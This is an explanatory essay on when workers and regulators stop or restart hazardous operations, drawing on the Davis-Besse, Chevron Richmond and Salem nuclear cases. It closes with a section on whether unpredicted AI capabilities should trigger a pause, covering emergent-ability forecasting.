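The NRC's inspector general found that senior officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). The trade magazine ENR reported that the inspector general also concluded staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticized the inspector general's report. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the conclusion about finances, though FirstEnergy had told the NRC that an early shutdown could be costly and could cause power shortages in Ohio.

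GAO and the NRC also disagreed about whether the estimate met the NRC's guidelines, which generally rule out license changes that add more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of core damage. GAO compared that limit with the estimate of 1 in 18,500 and found the risk about five times too high. The NRC (2004) replied that the plant would run for only seven weeks of the year, which brought the yearly average within the limit. A shorter run does carry less risk, but by this method a reactor with a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk of core damage could run for a week and still pass.

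GAO mainly criticized the NRC's process and didn't necessarily question the decision itself, given how little the NRC knew and that no accident followed. The lack of an accident is weak evidence, since a reactor with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would also avoid it 99 times in 100. The NRC had no specific guidance for ordering a shutdown, used its guidance on license changes instead, and didn't give FirstEnergy a written assessment until a year later. GAO also described a catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown but needed a shutdown to get that proof. The NRC answered that its lawyers hadn't objected to the order and that legal reasons weren't why it dropped the order.

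The decision came at a meeting on November 28, 2001. Brian Sheron, the key decision-maker, asked his staff whether they could accept operation until February 16, and three objected. According to GAO's consultants, he then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until then, and nobody did. The second question reversed the burden of proof that INPO expects plants to apply. Under INPO's standard, the three objections would have been reason enough to stop.

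### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgment

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, covering the factors to consider, the weight of each and the standard of evidence. The NRC refused, arguing that its existing rules cover the vast majority of cases and that in a unique situation its most senior managers should decide after consulting staff experts. The IAEA gives some support for relying on judgment in *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020). It warns that risk estimates rest on assumptions and are incomplete, and advises combining them with other factors, such as good engineering practice.

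A fixed rule has the same advantage as the line that Hayes's shift managers drew in advance. If the NRC had required every susceptible reactor to inspect by December 31 or shut down, FirstEnergy couldn't have bargained for seven more weeks. But the rule would have gained only that time. The NRC points out that a December shutdown would have found the same corrosion. If the cavity had been growing for years, the bigger failure was that nobody recognized the warning signs.

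Judgment worked better at another reactor, D.C. Cook Unit 2. The NRC let it wait until mid-January because it had already been shut down for about a month that fall, which reduced its risk. A rigid deadline would have ignored that difference. Under a rule that made stopping the default and required written reasons for any exception, the NRC could still have given Cook the extra weeks, but it would have had to explain in 2001 why Davis-Besse should have them too.

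#### False alarms

Frequent needless stops can make people trust the rule less. Economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Workers who have sat through hundreds of needless stops may similarly start to explain away warning signs and ignore the rule.

Supporters of a strict rule can reply that counting every sign as new overstates the problem. If the crew finds and confirms the cause of each false alarm, the same sign need not stop them again. The crew can also start with a cheaper response. If pausing one task and checking a second instrument costs $100,000 instead of $2 million, the threshold in the example falls to 1 in 100,000. Both replies depend on managers paying for the investigation and not blaming the person who stopped work.

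#### Too much caution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids any action that could cause serious harm, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Running a reactor whose safety is in doubt is risky, but shutting it down may cause power shortages or lead utilities to burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. The stopping formula has a related weakness when losses are enormous. If L were $10 trillion, a $2 million stop would be worthwhile at a 1 in 5 million chance of that loss, so almost any oddity would justify stopping.

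Conservative decision-making avoids part of this problem because it applies to actual mismatches, not to every harm people can imagine, and because engineers have already studied the safe state. People can also usually restart a plant after stopping it, but they can't undo a meltdown. Sunstein's objection is much stronger where stopping is itself dangerous, as it was at Chernobyl.

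## Why workers often do not stop, and what helps

The stopping formula often favors stopping in response to warning signs that will almost always turn out to be harmless. In practice, people often continue even when they have clear authority to stop and a written rule requires it. Most research on the reasons relies on workers' own accounts, though a few researchers have observed crews at work, and airlines can use flight recordings to count how often crews continue.

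### What researchers have found

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping work depends on more than a worker's willingness. People held back because they feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk, or thought nobody would find them credible. Experience and job security also mattered. A written stop-work policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason. Support from managers and teammates also helped.

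Focus groups record what people are willing to say in front of colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the *How are stop work decisions made?* episode of The Safety of Work podcast that the team never saw anyone decide to stop.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Jop Havinga observed decisions about stopping work during three months at a water utility. The findings come mainly from days he spent with six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks and burst pipes. He counted a stop whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not finishing it that way. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and more than half the days he observed included a stop.

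The crews handed over a job because another crew had better tools or more people, because the shift was ending, or because the repair would cut off customers' water at dinnertime. They didn't think of these handovers as safety decisions, and nobody asked for a justification.

Written procedures had much less effect. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator realized that a job was inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Nearly all the crews thought at least one checklist item was impossible to meet, but they kept working because the next crew would face the same item under the same conditions. The researchers concluded that employers should offer workers another way to get the job done, instead of relying on stop-work policies and assertiveness training.

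Operators also told Havinga that they handed over jobs when they couldn't diagnose the fault. He never saw this happen, but their accounts suggest that not understanding a problem can be an ordinary reason to stop if someone better equipped can take over.

These findings come from one employer. Much of the difference from the focus groups is due to the broad definition of a stop, because passing on a leaking water meter is far easier than shutting down a refinery unit. The researchers didn't measure whether the stops reduced accidents. On the podcast, Havinga accepted that difficult stop-work decisions exist, and suggested that employers could avoid many of them by organizing work differently.

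Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in western Canada for a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*. The interviewees found formal schemes counterproductive because stopping work led to bureaucracy and a possible reprimand, and they relied more on casually warning a colleague. In *The eyes and ears of the railway*, Fisher and Chung (2025) interviewed British train drivers about how they judge hazards and what they do when company instructions contradict their expertise. They argue that safety programs often overlook the part such workers play.

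### The Chevron Richmond fire

At about 3:50 p.m. on August 6, 2012, an operator making routine checks at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle 18 inches across under an insulated pipe that was dripping 14 feet above the ground. The pipe carried light gas oil, which is flammable, at about 640°F. The operator saw no way to isolate the pipe from the rest of the process, so stopping the flow meant shutting down the unit.

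The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader came to look. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), they saw about 40 drips a minute and judged the leak serious but didn't think it required a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, which taped off a 20-by-20-foot area. At about 5 p.m. the team leader had the flow to the pipe reduced.

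Two inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe's walls, but that measurements, some only two months old, showed enough metal to last until the next major maintenance shutdown in 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as a support rubbing against the pipe, and considered clamping the leak.

The measurements didn't justify that conclusion. Carbon steel containing little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel containing more, and Chevron had historically measured this line at fittings that were high in silicon. It had no measuring point on the 52-inch length of pipe that later burst, which contained 0.01 percent silicon. The elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent. In 2009, Chevron's own metallurgists had recommended inspecting every piece of pipe exposed to this kind of corrosion, but the refinery never did so on this line.

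The group wanted to find the hole before choosing between a repair and a shutdown, which meant removing insulation from a pipe in use. Someone on the ground pulled at the insulation with a pike pole, a long pole with a metal hook. The pipe moved, so they decided this was too dangerous and stopped. Contractors built a scaffold under the leak, and two firefighters climbed it and began cutting away the metal sheathing. White vapor came out, but they continued. Then insulation soaked in hot oil caught fire a few feet from them.

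Hose crews put out the fire and the two men came down. The firefighters then used the hoses to knock off more insulation, and saw that liquid was now spraying from the pipe. The managers decided only then to shut down the unit, a process that takes hours. The tip of the pike pole matched an apparent puncture in the failed pipe, and the Board concluded that the attempts to find and control the leak had made it worse.

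The pipe ruptured soon afterward, and a dense cloud of hot vapor engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped just before the cloud ignited at 6:33 p.m., about two minutes after the release. The other, a firefighter, was inside a fire engine that the crew had parked in the supposedly safe area, about 65 feet from the leak. His protective clothing allowed him to get out through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

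#### What happened to stop-work authority

Some of the people at the pipe were uncomfortable with removing the insulation. Some recommended shutting down the unit, but they left the decision to the managers who were there, and nobody formally used stop-work authority.

The refinery's own surveys had already shown that employees became less willing to stop work between 2008 and 2010. In 2010 the refinery had also kept a unit running with another leak of hot, flammable liquid. The Board criticized Chevron for relying on stop-work authority without allowing for its weaknesses. People may think the decision belongs to someone more senior, hesitate to delay the job, or fear reprisal. The Board also faulted the regulator for not making the refinery act on the survey results.

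The Board cited a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy, of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services. The workers reported intervening in 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. Those who hadn't intervened mainly worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted they could get the person to stop. The true rate could well be lower, because the workers were reporting their own behavior.

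Stop-work authority was also poorly suited to the decision at Richmond. If a firefighter had refused to climb the scaffold, the unit would still have been running and someone else might have gone up. California's later refinery rule deals with this by letting any employee recommend shutting down the whole unit.

### Airline crews and unstable approaches

The best measurements come from aviation. An airliner's approach is "stable" if the plane is on the correct path at the right speed, with its wheels down and its flaps set for landing. Airlines typically require this by 1,000 feet above the runway in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable below that height, the crew must break off the landing and climb away, a maneuver called a go-around.

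The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation safety, reported in 2017 that crews go around on only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. It estimated that up to 4 percent of all approaches are unstable. If 4 percent were unstable, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and crews would land from about 388 of them.

These crews have almost everything that stop-work programs try to provide. They are highly trained, they have the authority, and the rule gives them numbers to check so that they don't have to diagnose anything. Experience explains a figure as low as 3 percent better than ignorance of the rule does. Unstable approaches usually end in normal landings, so pilots learn that the rule is stricter than the danger seems to require. The foundation found that many of the pilots it surveyed considered the criteria unrealistic, and that airline managers did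 little about noncompliance.

Go-arounds carry risks too, because the crew must suddenly add power and climb while reconfiguring the aircraft, often close to other traffic. The foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome. That figure probably overstates the danger, because uneventful go-arounds are less likely to be reported. The foundation recommended that airlines make their go-around criteria more realistic as well as enforce them.

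Flight recorders capture unstable approaches even when crews continue them, so airlines can calculate how often crews abandon an unstable approach. Most stop-work programs can count only the stops. If a site records 50 stops in a year, its managers can't tell whether workers stopped nearly every time they should have or only one time in 30.

### What has been tried

#### Pressure to finish

Havinga's crews were more reluctant to hand over a job if customers had no water, if they would have to leave an open hole, or if no other crew was free. The downsides of stopping came up most often at the most remote depot, where crews were more likely to hear what had happened to the jobs they passed on. *The stop work authority approach*, a commentary in the safety trade magazine ISHN, points out that managers add to the pressure to keep working when they emphasize meeting deadlines.

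One remedy is to make stopping less disruptive. At Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that calls the team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Workers can therefore ask for help over a small doubt without deciding to halt production.

Crews at the water utility could pass a job to someone else, and they stopped work often, which suggests that this approach can work. But Havinga had no comparison group, so his findings don't show how much being able to pass on a job contributed to the stops.

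#### Deference to rank

At Richmond, the presence of managers gave everyone else a reason not to decide. Airlines have tried to counter this tendency with crew resource management, training that includes teaching junior crew to speak up. As Havinga and colleagues describe, some of this training made people more willing to challenge a superior in exercises, but studies of crew resource management as a whole haven't found that it improves safety. Accidents are too rare for studies to rule out a modest benefit, but the evidence doesn't support relying on assertiveness training alone.

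The nuclear industry gives the decision to a named, licensed person on the shift. That helps only if managers do not pressure that person. In 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about its Watts Bar plant, where control-room operators feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The agency was also concerned that managers outside the control room were unduly influencing operators.

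#### Doubt about one's own reading

People often look to others to decide whether something strange is a problem. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room while smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. Several of the students who didn't report the smoke thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapor.

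An experiment with students can't show how an experienced refinery crew would behave, but about 40 people gathered at the Richmond leak over the afternoon, and each could see the others keep working. Some firefighters also thought the pipe was at about 130°F, some 500 degrees below its actual temperature. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that some would probably have raised concerns if they had known how hot it was.

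Telling everyone the key readings and expected results before a job gives them a more reliable basis for judgment than their colleagues' reactions. Employers can also accept confusion as a reason to stop. One employer in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a trade magazine article, tells new employees during orientation that they may stop work if they don't understand the job. Neither practice has been shown at industrial sites to make people stop more often or to prevent accidents.

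#### Fear of losing work

Contractors are particularly exposed to retaliation because a company can drop them by not asking them back. Nuclear workers have some of the strongest legal protection. 10 CFR 50.7, which took effect in 1982, bars plant owners and their contractors from punishing employees for reporting possible violations to their employer or the NRC. The rule also protects employees who refuse to do something unlawful, if they have told the employer why it is unlawful.

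An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can separately fine the owner or act against the plant's license. The rule doesn't protect anyone from discipline for legitimate, unrelated reasons.

Its protection is weaker when nobody can explain the system's behavior. An operator who refuses to continue because two readings disagree may not be able to identify anything unlawful, so the clause on refusals may not cover the refusal. Reporting the disagreement as a safety concern is more clearly protected.

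Workers at refineries and chemical plants have less protection under general federal workplace law. They have only 30 days to complain of retaliation, and if the complaint is justified, the Department of Labor has to sue on their behalf. The United Steelworkers guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) explains that this law doesn't include stop-work authority. The guide encourages local unions to negotiate that authority into their contracts, but this doesn't help nonunion contractors.

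No study shows that anti-retaliation law makes workers more likely to stop. Retaliation at Millstone in the 1990s and the fear at Watts Bar in 2016 both arose while 10 CFR 50.7 was in force. The rule may have kept conditions from being worse, but legal remedies arrive months or years after a worker has had to decide whether to stop.

#### Waiting for certain danger

People often wait for proof of danger even when the rules don't require it. At Richmond, the drips, the moving pipe, the white vapor and the first fire were each a reason to shut down, but the managers waited until the pipe was spraying.

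A mandatory trigger sets the stopping point in advance, as Hayes's shift managers did for themselves. After the fire, Chevron introduced a leak protocol that would require a shutdown for a leak like this one. It relies on observable facts about the leak, so nobody has to persuade a manager that a disaster is coming. The Board considered the protocol an improvement but had no results to judge it by.

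Airlines have had a written trigger for go-arounds for years, so the go-around figures are a reason not to expect too much from written triggers. Triggers probably work best when a machine applies them, as in an automatic reactor trip, or when someone regularly checks whether people followed them and asks about the cases where they didn't. A refinery could make these checks by reviewing every leak, including those it repaired without a shutdown.

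#### False alarms and the response to them

Stop-work policies usually promise not to blame anyone who stops in good faith, but the promise means little if managers treat people differently afterward. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, describes a high-risk plant where written procedures let operators start an emergency shutdown without approval (CCPS, 2018). The training was clear, and operators said they understood it. But management failed to support the authority, and investigations undermined the shutdown process. An explosion there injured people and damaged the plant.

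A stop-work policy can also expose workers to blame. Some employers make workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and Havinga and colleagues note that this can become a way to hold them accountable after an accident. A worker who missed a warning sign could then be blamed for not stopping, and stopping unnecessarily would still delay the job.

Managers can respond better by thanking the person who stopped work, even if there was no danger. In a much-repeated story from the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so aircraft in the air diverted to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend him.

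At the water utility, operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not been punished for it. One told Havinga that the official safety slogan was "just a thing that people say," but that people took you seriously if you stopped. Workers in the focus groups also said that support from managers made stopping easier. Nobody appears to have tested whether thanking people for false alarms helps by comparing similar sites that do and don't do it, so the evidence for it comes from interviews and stories. It takes little effort, though, and gives the manager a chance to ask what the worker saw and get the cause confirmed.

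## Restarting after a stop

After work stops, someone has to decide when it can resume. The pressure to restart grows as the stop goes on, even if nobody has learned anything new. Restart criteria set out what people must know or fix before work resumes.

The people who write the restart criteria must decide whether to require finding the cause or only removing the danger. Removing the danger is enough when everyone can see what it is. If a crew stops because a guardrail is missing, they can put one up without finding out who took it. When the behavior is unexplained, nobody can be sure that the danger has gone. A pump that shook on Monday and runs smoothly on Tuesday may still have a loose part that has shifted and could shift back.

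A team can sometimes make a repair that would work for any of the suspected causes. If engineers can't tell whether a relay has a dirty contact or a weak spring, replacing the whole relay fixes either problem. A new relay won't help if the fault is in the wiring.

The criteria also have to specify who decides. A manager close to the work knows the equipment best but usually has production targets to meet, and this can be true of the person with ultimate work authority on an offshore platform. An outsider is slower and knows less, but has no reason to hurry. A sensible compromise is to let the local manager approve a restart when the cause is confirmed and to require an independent reviewer when it isn't, because the decision then rests on judgment, which is easier to distort under pressure than a measurement.

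### Salem, 1983

In February 1983, Unit 1 at the Salem nuclear plant restarted with a fault in its automatic shutdown system that nobody had noticed.

The current that held up the control rods passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would drop the rods. The automatic system opened a breaker through a small device called an undervoltage trip attachment. The operators' manual switch also triggered a separate device, the shunt trip, so it could open the breakers even if the attachments stuck.

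On February 22, during a startup at 20 percent power, the plant lost part of its electrical supply. Alarms sounded, equipment stopped, and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to reattach it first. According to a later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the automatic system had signaled a trip about three seconds before the manual one, and both breakers had failed to open.

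The reactor had shut down, so nobody realized that the automatic trip had failed. According to the company's account in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), the investigation focused on the reasons for the manual trip and the related events. A computer had printed the sequence of events, but the company had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and the staff who did these reviews weren't very familiar with the printout's timing entries.

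After the plant restarted, both breakers again failed to open on February 25, at 12 percent power, and this time about 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor by hand. The control panel showed that the automatic system had signaled a trip, but the operators neither understood nor trusted the display and acted on their own reading of the plant's condition. The next day, after questions from NRC staff, the company reexamined the February 22 printout and found the earlier failure.

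A reactor that keeps running when it should trip can build up enough pressure to rupture its cooling circuit, and the core may then melt. The NRC analysis put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 430 for each event. That may be too high, because the model didn't account for the reactor's low power.

#### The repair that seemed to work

Breakers had already failed on Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, one in a test in August 1982 and one when it didn't open during a real trip on January 6, 1983. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the company concluded that dirt and corrosion had made the undervoltage attachment bind. Workers cleaned, lubricated and adjusted it, along with all the attachments on Unit 1, while a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised. Both breakers worked properly in real trips on February 20, but both failed two days later.

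The company had a plausible cause and expert supervision, but the successful result showed only that the breakers could work, and they had worked before the repair too. The NRC later included corrosion from improper lubrication in January among the possible causes of the February failures, so the repair may have made matters worse. The work hadn't followed Westinghouse's latest recommendations, and the company said it hadn't known about two maintenance bulletins Westinghouse published in 1974.

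#### Restarting before anyone knew the exact cause

The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01*, dated February 25, 1983, the day of the second failure, already attributed the problem to a sticking part. That was probably right, but it didn't explain why the part stuck. Inspectors found six possible contributors, including dirt, wear and a lack of lubrication, and thought their effects had added up. A laboratory then found that a spring in one attachment could weaken the attachment's push on the breaker. One Unit 1 breaker needed 38 ounces of force to trip, although Westinghouse expected no more than 31.

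Some of the evidence was gone by then. Workers had lubricated all but one of the failed attachments soon after the second failure, and nobody could make those fail again. The remaining one was damaged before the laboratory could inspect it.

In its March 29 report, the NRC accepted that Salem could restart once the company had completed a list of short-term actions, even though the cause was not settled. The staff relied partly on the reasoning that all the suspected contributors came with age and use, so a new attachment would probably work.

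| Safeguard | What the NRC report called for at Salem |
|---|---|
| Replace the suspect part | New undervoltage attachments on all four Unit 1 breakers |
| Test it first | 25 trips at the manufacturer, 10 more on the breaker, then a timed test |
| Set limits in advance | Reject any attachment that fails once; tell the NRC before correcting any breaker that needs more than 31 ounces |
| Watch more closely | Test each main breaker monthly instead of every two months |
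| Strengthen the backup | Operators trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panel confirms a trip signal |
| Set a date to look again | Long-term test plan by May 1983; a replacement interval within six months of startup |

Thirty-five successful trips in a row are weak evidence that an attachment is reliable. If an attachment fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n tests is (1 − p)^n. An attachment that sticks about one time in 12 (p ≈ 0.08) therefore has a 5 percent chance of passing 35 tests. The NRC analysis assumed a normal failure rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 for each half of the trip system, and showing that by testing would take about 2,000 trips without a failure. The company promised a 2,000-trip bench test, but only half of the trips would use the undervoltage attachment, and the test would come after the restart.

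The decision to restart therefore depended heavily on the argument about age and on the operators. NRC staff checked that the operators could complete every control-room step of a manual shutdown in less than half a minute. In the worst case they analyzed, tripping the turbine within about a minute and a half would keep the pressure within design limits. But in a sample of five operators' tests, only one listed all seven steps correctly. The NRC required the operators to practice in the control room before the restart. Engineers later rewired the system so that an automatic signal would also activate the shunt trip, which previously only the operators could do.

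### What a review after a trip must establish

On July 8, 1983, the NRC sent the owners of all American reactors Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram," a foreseeable upset in which the reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't. The letter calls for a review after every unscheduled shutdown, so that its causes and the response of safety equipment are "fully understood prior to plant restart."

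The letter asked owners to report under oath, within 120 days, how far they met the NRC's positions and when they would make any improvements. It wasn't a formal order, despite the word "required" in its title, and an owner could decline an item by giving a safety reason.

After reading the replies, NRC staff combined the best practices into guidelines. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists what the review should establish before anyone authorizes a restart:

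- The reviewers have determined the root cause and the sequence of events.
- Staff have taken near-term action to remedy the cause.
- The main safety systems responded within their specified limits.
- The review hasn't uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

The item on safety systems would have mattered most at Salem. The staff knew why they had tripped the reactor on February 22, so reviewers who considered only the cause could have approved the restart. A reviewer who compared the printout with what the breakers should have done would have seen that the breakers did not respond to an automatic trip signal.

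Two people lead the review. One is at least a shift supervisor and holds or has held a senior operator's license for the plant. The other is a technical adviser or an engineer trained to analyze plant upsets. If either disagrees with restarting, the plant must stay shut down until its operations review committee, or a similar group, has examined the trip. The committee also examines the trip if the reviewers can't meet one of the criteria. Staff should also preserve the physical evidence, as doing so would have helped the laboratory at Salem.

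The guidelines let a plant restart with an unknown cause if the committee is satisfied, which is looser than "fully understood" suggests. Salem's procedure lets the operations manager approve a restart when the cause is clear and everything worked as designed. Otherwise the committee reviews an investigation and the general manager decides. NRC staff asked why the general manager didn't decide every time. The company answered that he or his assistant would always be informed and could overrule the operations manager.

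This gives the difficult cases to someone more senior but not independent, since the general manager is responsible for running the plant. Another department also reviews every trip, but its job is to prevent a repeat, not to approve the restart.

### When the NRC controls the restart

After the most serious problems, the NRC decides when the plant can restart. It follows Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), which was still current in the manual's August 2026 contents list. The procedure can apply when a plant shuts down because of significant performance problems or after a significant event. The NRC added the significant-event condition on the advice of a task force that studied the Davis-Besse cavity.

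When NRC managers decide how closely to oversee a plant, they consider how much the owner still has to discover about its problems. Normal oversight may be enough if the owner understands them and has a suitable plan. An owner that is still finding out what is wrong is more likely to come under the closer control of Chapter 0350.

The head of the NRC's regional office appoints a panel, typically of nine NRC staff from the region and headquarters, including an inspector based at the plant. The panel writes a restart checklist. An issue goes on the list if, for example, it is rated above the lowest grade of risk, involves a cited violation of the license, or shows that managers failed to prevent an earlier problem from recurring. New problems found during the shutdown also go on the list if they meet the criteria, even if they are unrelated to the original reason for the shutdown.

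Each entry records the issue's risk, who is responsible for it, its root cause and the progress of repairs. A separate document explains why each issue is listed. The panel must justify leaving selected issues unresolved until after the restart, and it also examines an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture.

When the list is complete, the panel sends a written recommendation to the regional head, who normally approves the restart with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the plant is shut down under an NRC order, the agency's commissioners or its top staff official may also have to agree. Before approval, the panel asks NRC staff for any concerns about restarting and holds a public meeting, usually near the plant. The panel normally stays in place for three to six months after the restart and checks every quarter whether the repairs have worked.

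The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) restart process separates the people who fix a plant from those who approve its restart. It leaves some room for bargaining, because the NRC seeks the owner's agreement on what goes on the restart checklist. The process takes far too much staff time for a stop that lasts an afternoon, but a smaller site can still use a written checklist and a separate approver.

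### When nobody finds the cause

Suppose a large compressor shuts itself down because of high vibration, and technicians take it apart, find nothing wrong and reassemble it. If it has to stay shut down until someone finds the cause, it might never run again. But restarting it as though nothing had happened would mean assuming there was no fault just because the technicians didn't find one.

A limited restart is a third option. The team could run the compressor at half speed, where its rotating parts carry a quarter of the energy, and keep people out of the room. They could add a second vibration sensor of a different type and record both continuously. If normal vibration is 2 millimeters per second and the alarm is set at 7, they could agree beforehand to stop at 4. They could also make the permission to run expire after two weeks, so that someone has to inspect the machine and argue for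 continuing.

Two weeks without trouble at half speed wouldn't show that full speed is safe, since the fault may appear only under a heavier load. The team would have to raise the speed in steps and stop for a review at each one.

Engineers have to check that a system is safe at reduced power before relying on it, because lower power isn't always safer. Chernobyl's reactor, for example, was especially unstable at low power. A preset stopping point works only if the warning comes early enough to stop the machine before an accident. If a part could break without warning and kill someone, the machine should stay off until the team has found the cause or moved everyone out of danger.

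### How restarts go wrong

Teams often accept the first plausible cause, as Salem's staff did when they blamed dirt and corrosion in January. A good check is to see whether changing the suspected cause makes the fault appear and disappear. If it doesn't, the cause is still a guess, even if the equipment now works.

A deadline can also affect what an investigation finds. If a company has promised customers power from Monday, the investigation tends to end by Sunday, and staff tend to respond to a failed test by testing again. Salem's draft program for its breakers would have required 10, 40 or 50 trips, depending on how many times the attachment failed. The NRC's consultant objected that even one failure put the device's reliability in doubt, however many successes followed. The company may have had no deadline in mind, but a test that allows retries is easy to pass when time is short. Setting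 the pass mark before testing, and announcing the restart date only after the review, makes it harder for a deadline to influence the result.

The person who ordered the work may also end up clearing it. When Salem's staff wrote the January work orders, they classed the breaker maintenance as unrelated to safety. They didn't consult the engineering department first, although the company's procedures required it. Because of that classification, the quality assurance department never reviewed the work.

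### A checklist for judging a restart

1. Has someone written down what people expected to happen and what happened instead?
2. Has the team confirmed the cause with evidence that could have proved it wrong? If not, would the repair work for every cause they still suspect?
3. Did all the safety equipment respond as it should have, including any whose failure a backup could have hidden?
4. Did staff save the failed parts and the data before starting repairs?
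5. Did the team set the pass mark before testing, and did the equipment pass without retries?
6. Can the person approving the restart say no without missing a production target?
7. Can a reviewer with doubts block the restart until someone else has examined them?
8. If the cause is still unknown, what limits apply, what reading will make people stop again, and when does the permission to run expire?

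## Should an unpredicted AI capability trigger a pause?

Nearly every rule so far depends on comparing what happened with what someone expected. Nuclear engineers predict a core's reactivity so closely that a 1 percent gap between prediction and measurement triggers a deadline. The equivalent for an AI model is a capability that its developer failed to predict or clearly underestimated. A norm of pausing over such gaps makes sense only if developers can forecast capabilities well enough for a miss to be informative.

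### How well developers can forecast abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then did much better.

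A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns credit only if every step is right. Its score is then p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Score on the whole task |
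|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a task with several steps is scored all-or-nothing, a model's accuracy on each step can climb steadily while its score on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

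This is only partly reassuring. A developer who had tracked accuracy on each step could have forecast the jump from 12 to 36 percent, but only by knowing in advance which steps mattered and how many the task had. Harm also tends to depend on completing the whole task. A break-in that fails at step 19 does little damage, and an attacker who succeeds 36 percent of the time can try again.

Some of a model's abilities may still be undiscovered when its developer finishes testing. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to questions for a model that OpenAI was already selling. Without any change to the model, its score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent.

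Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once tried to build forecasting into its safety rules. It wanted any model that passed its tests to stay below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that after a year it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, because its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions." It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

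Outside forecasters have also struggled to predict AI capabilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts and other specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

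A more consequential forecasting miss came to light in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

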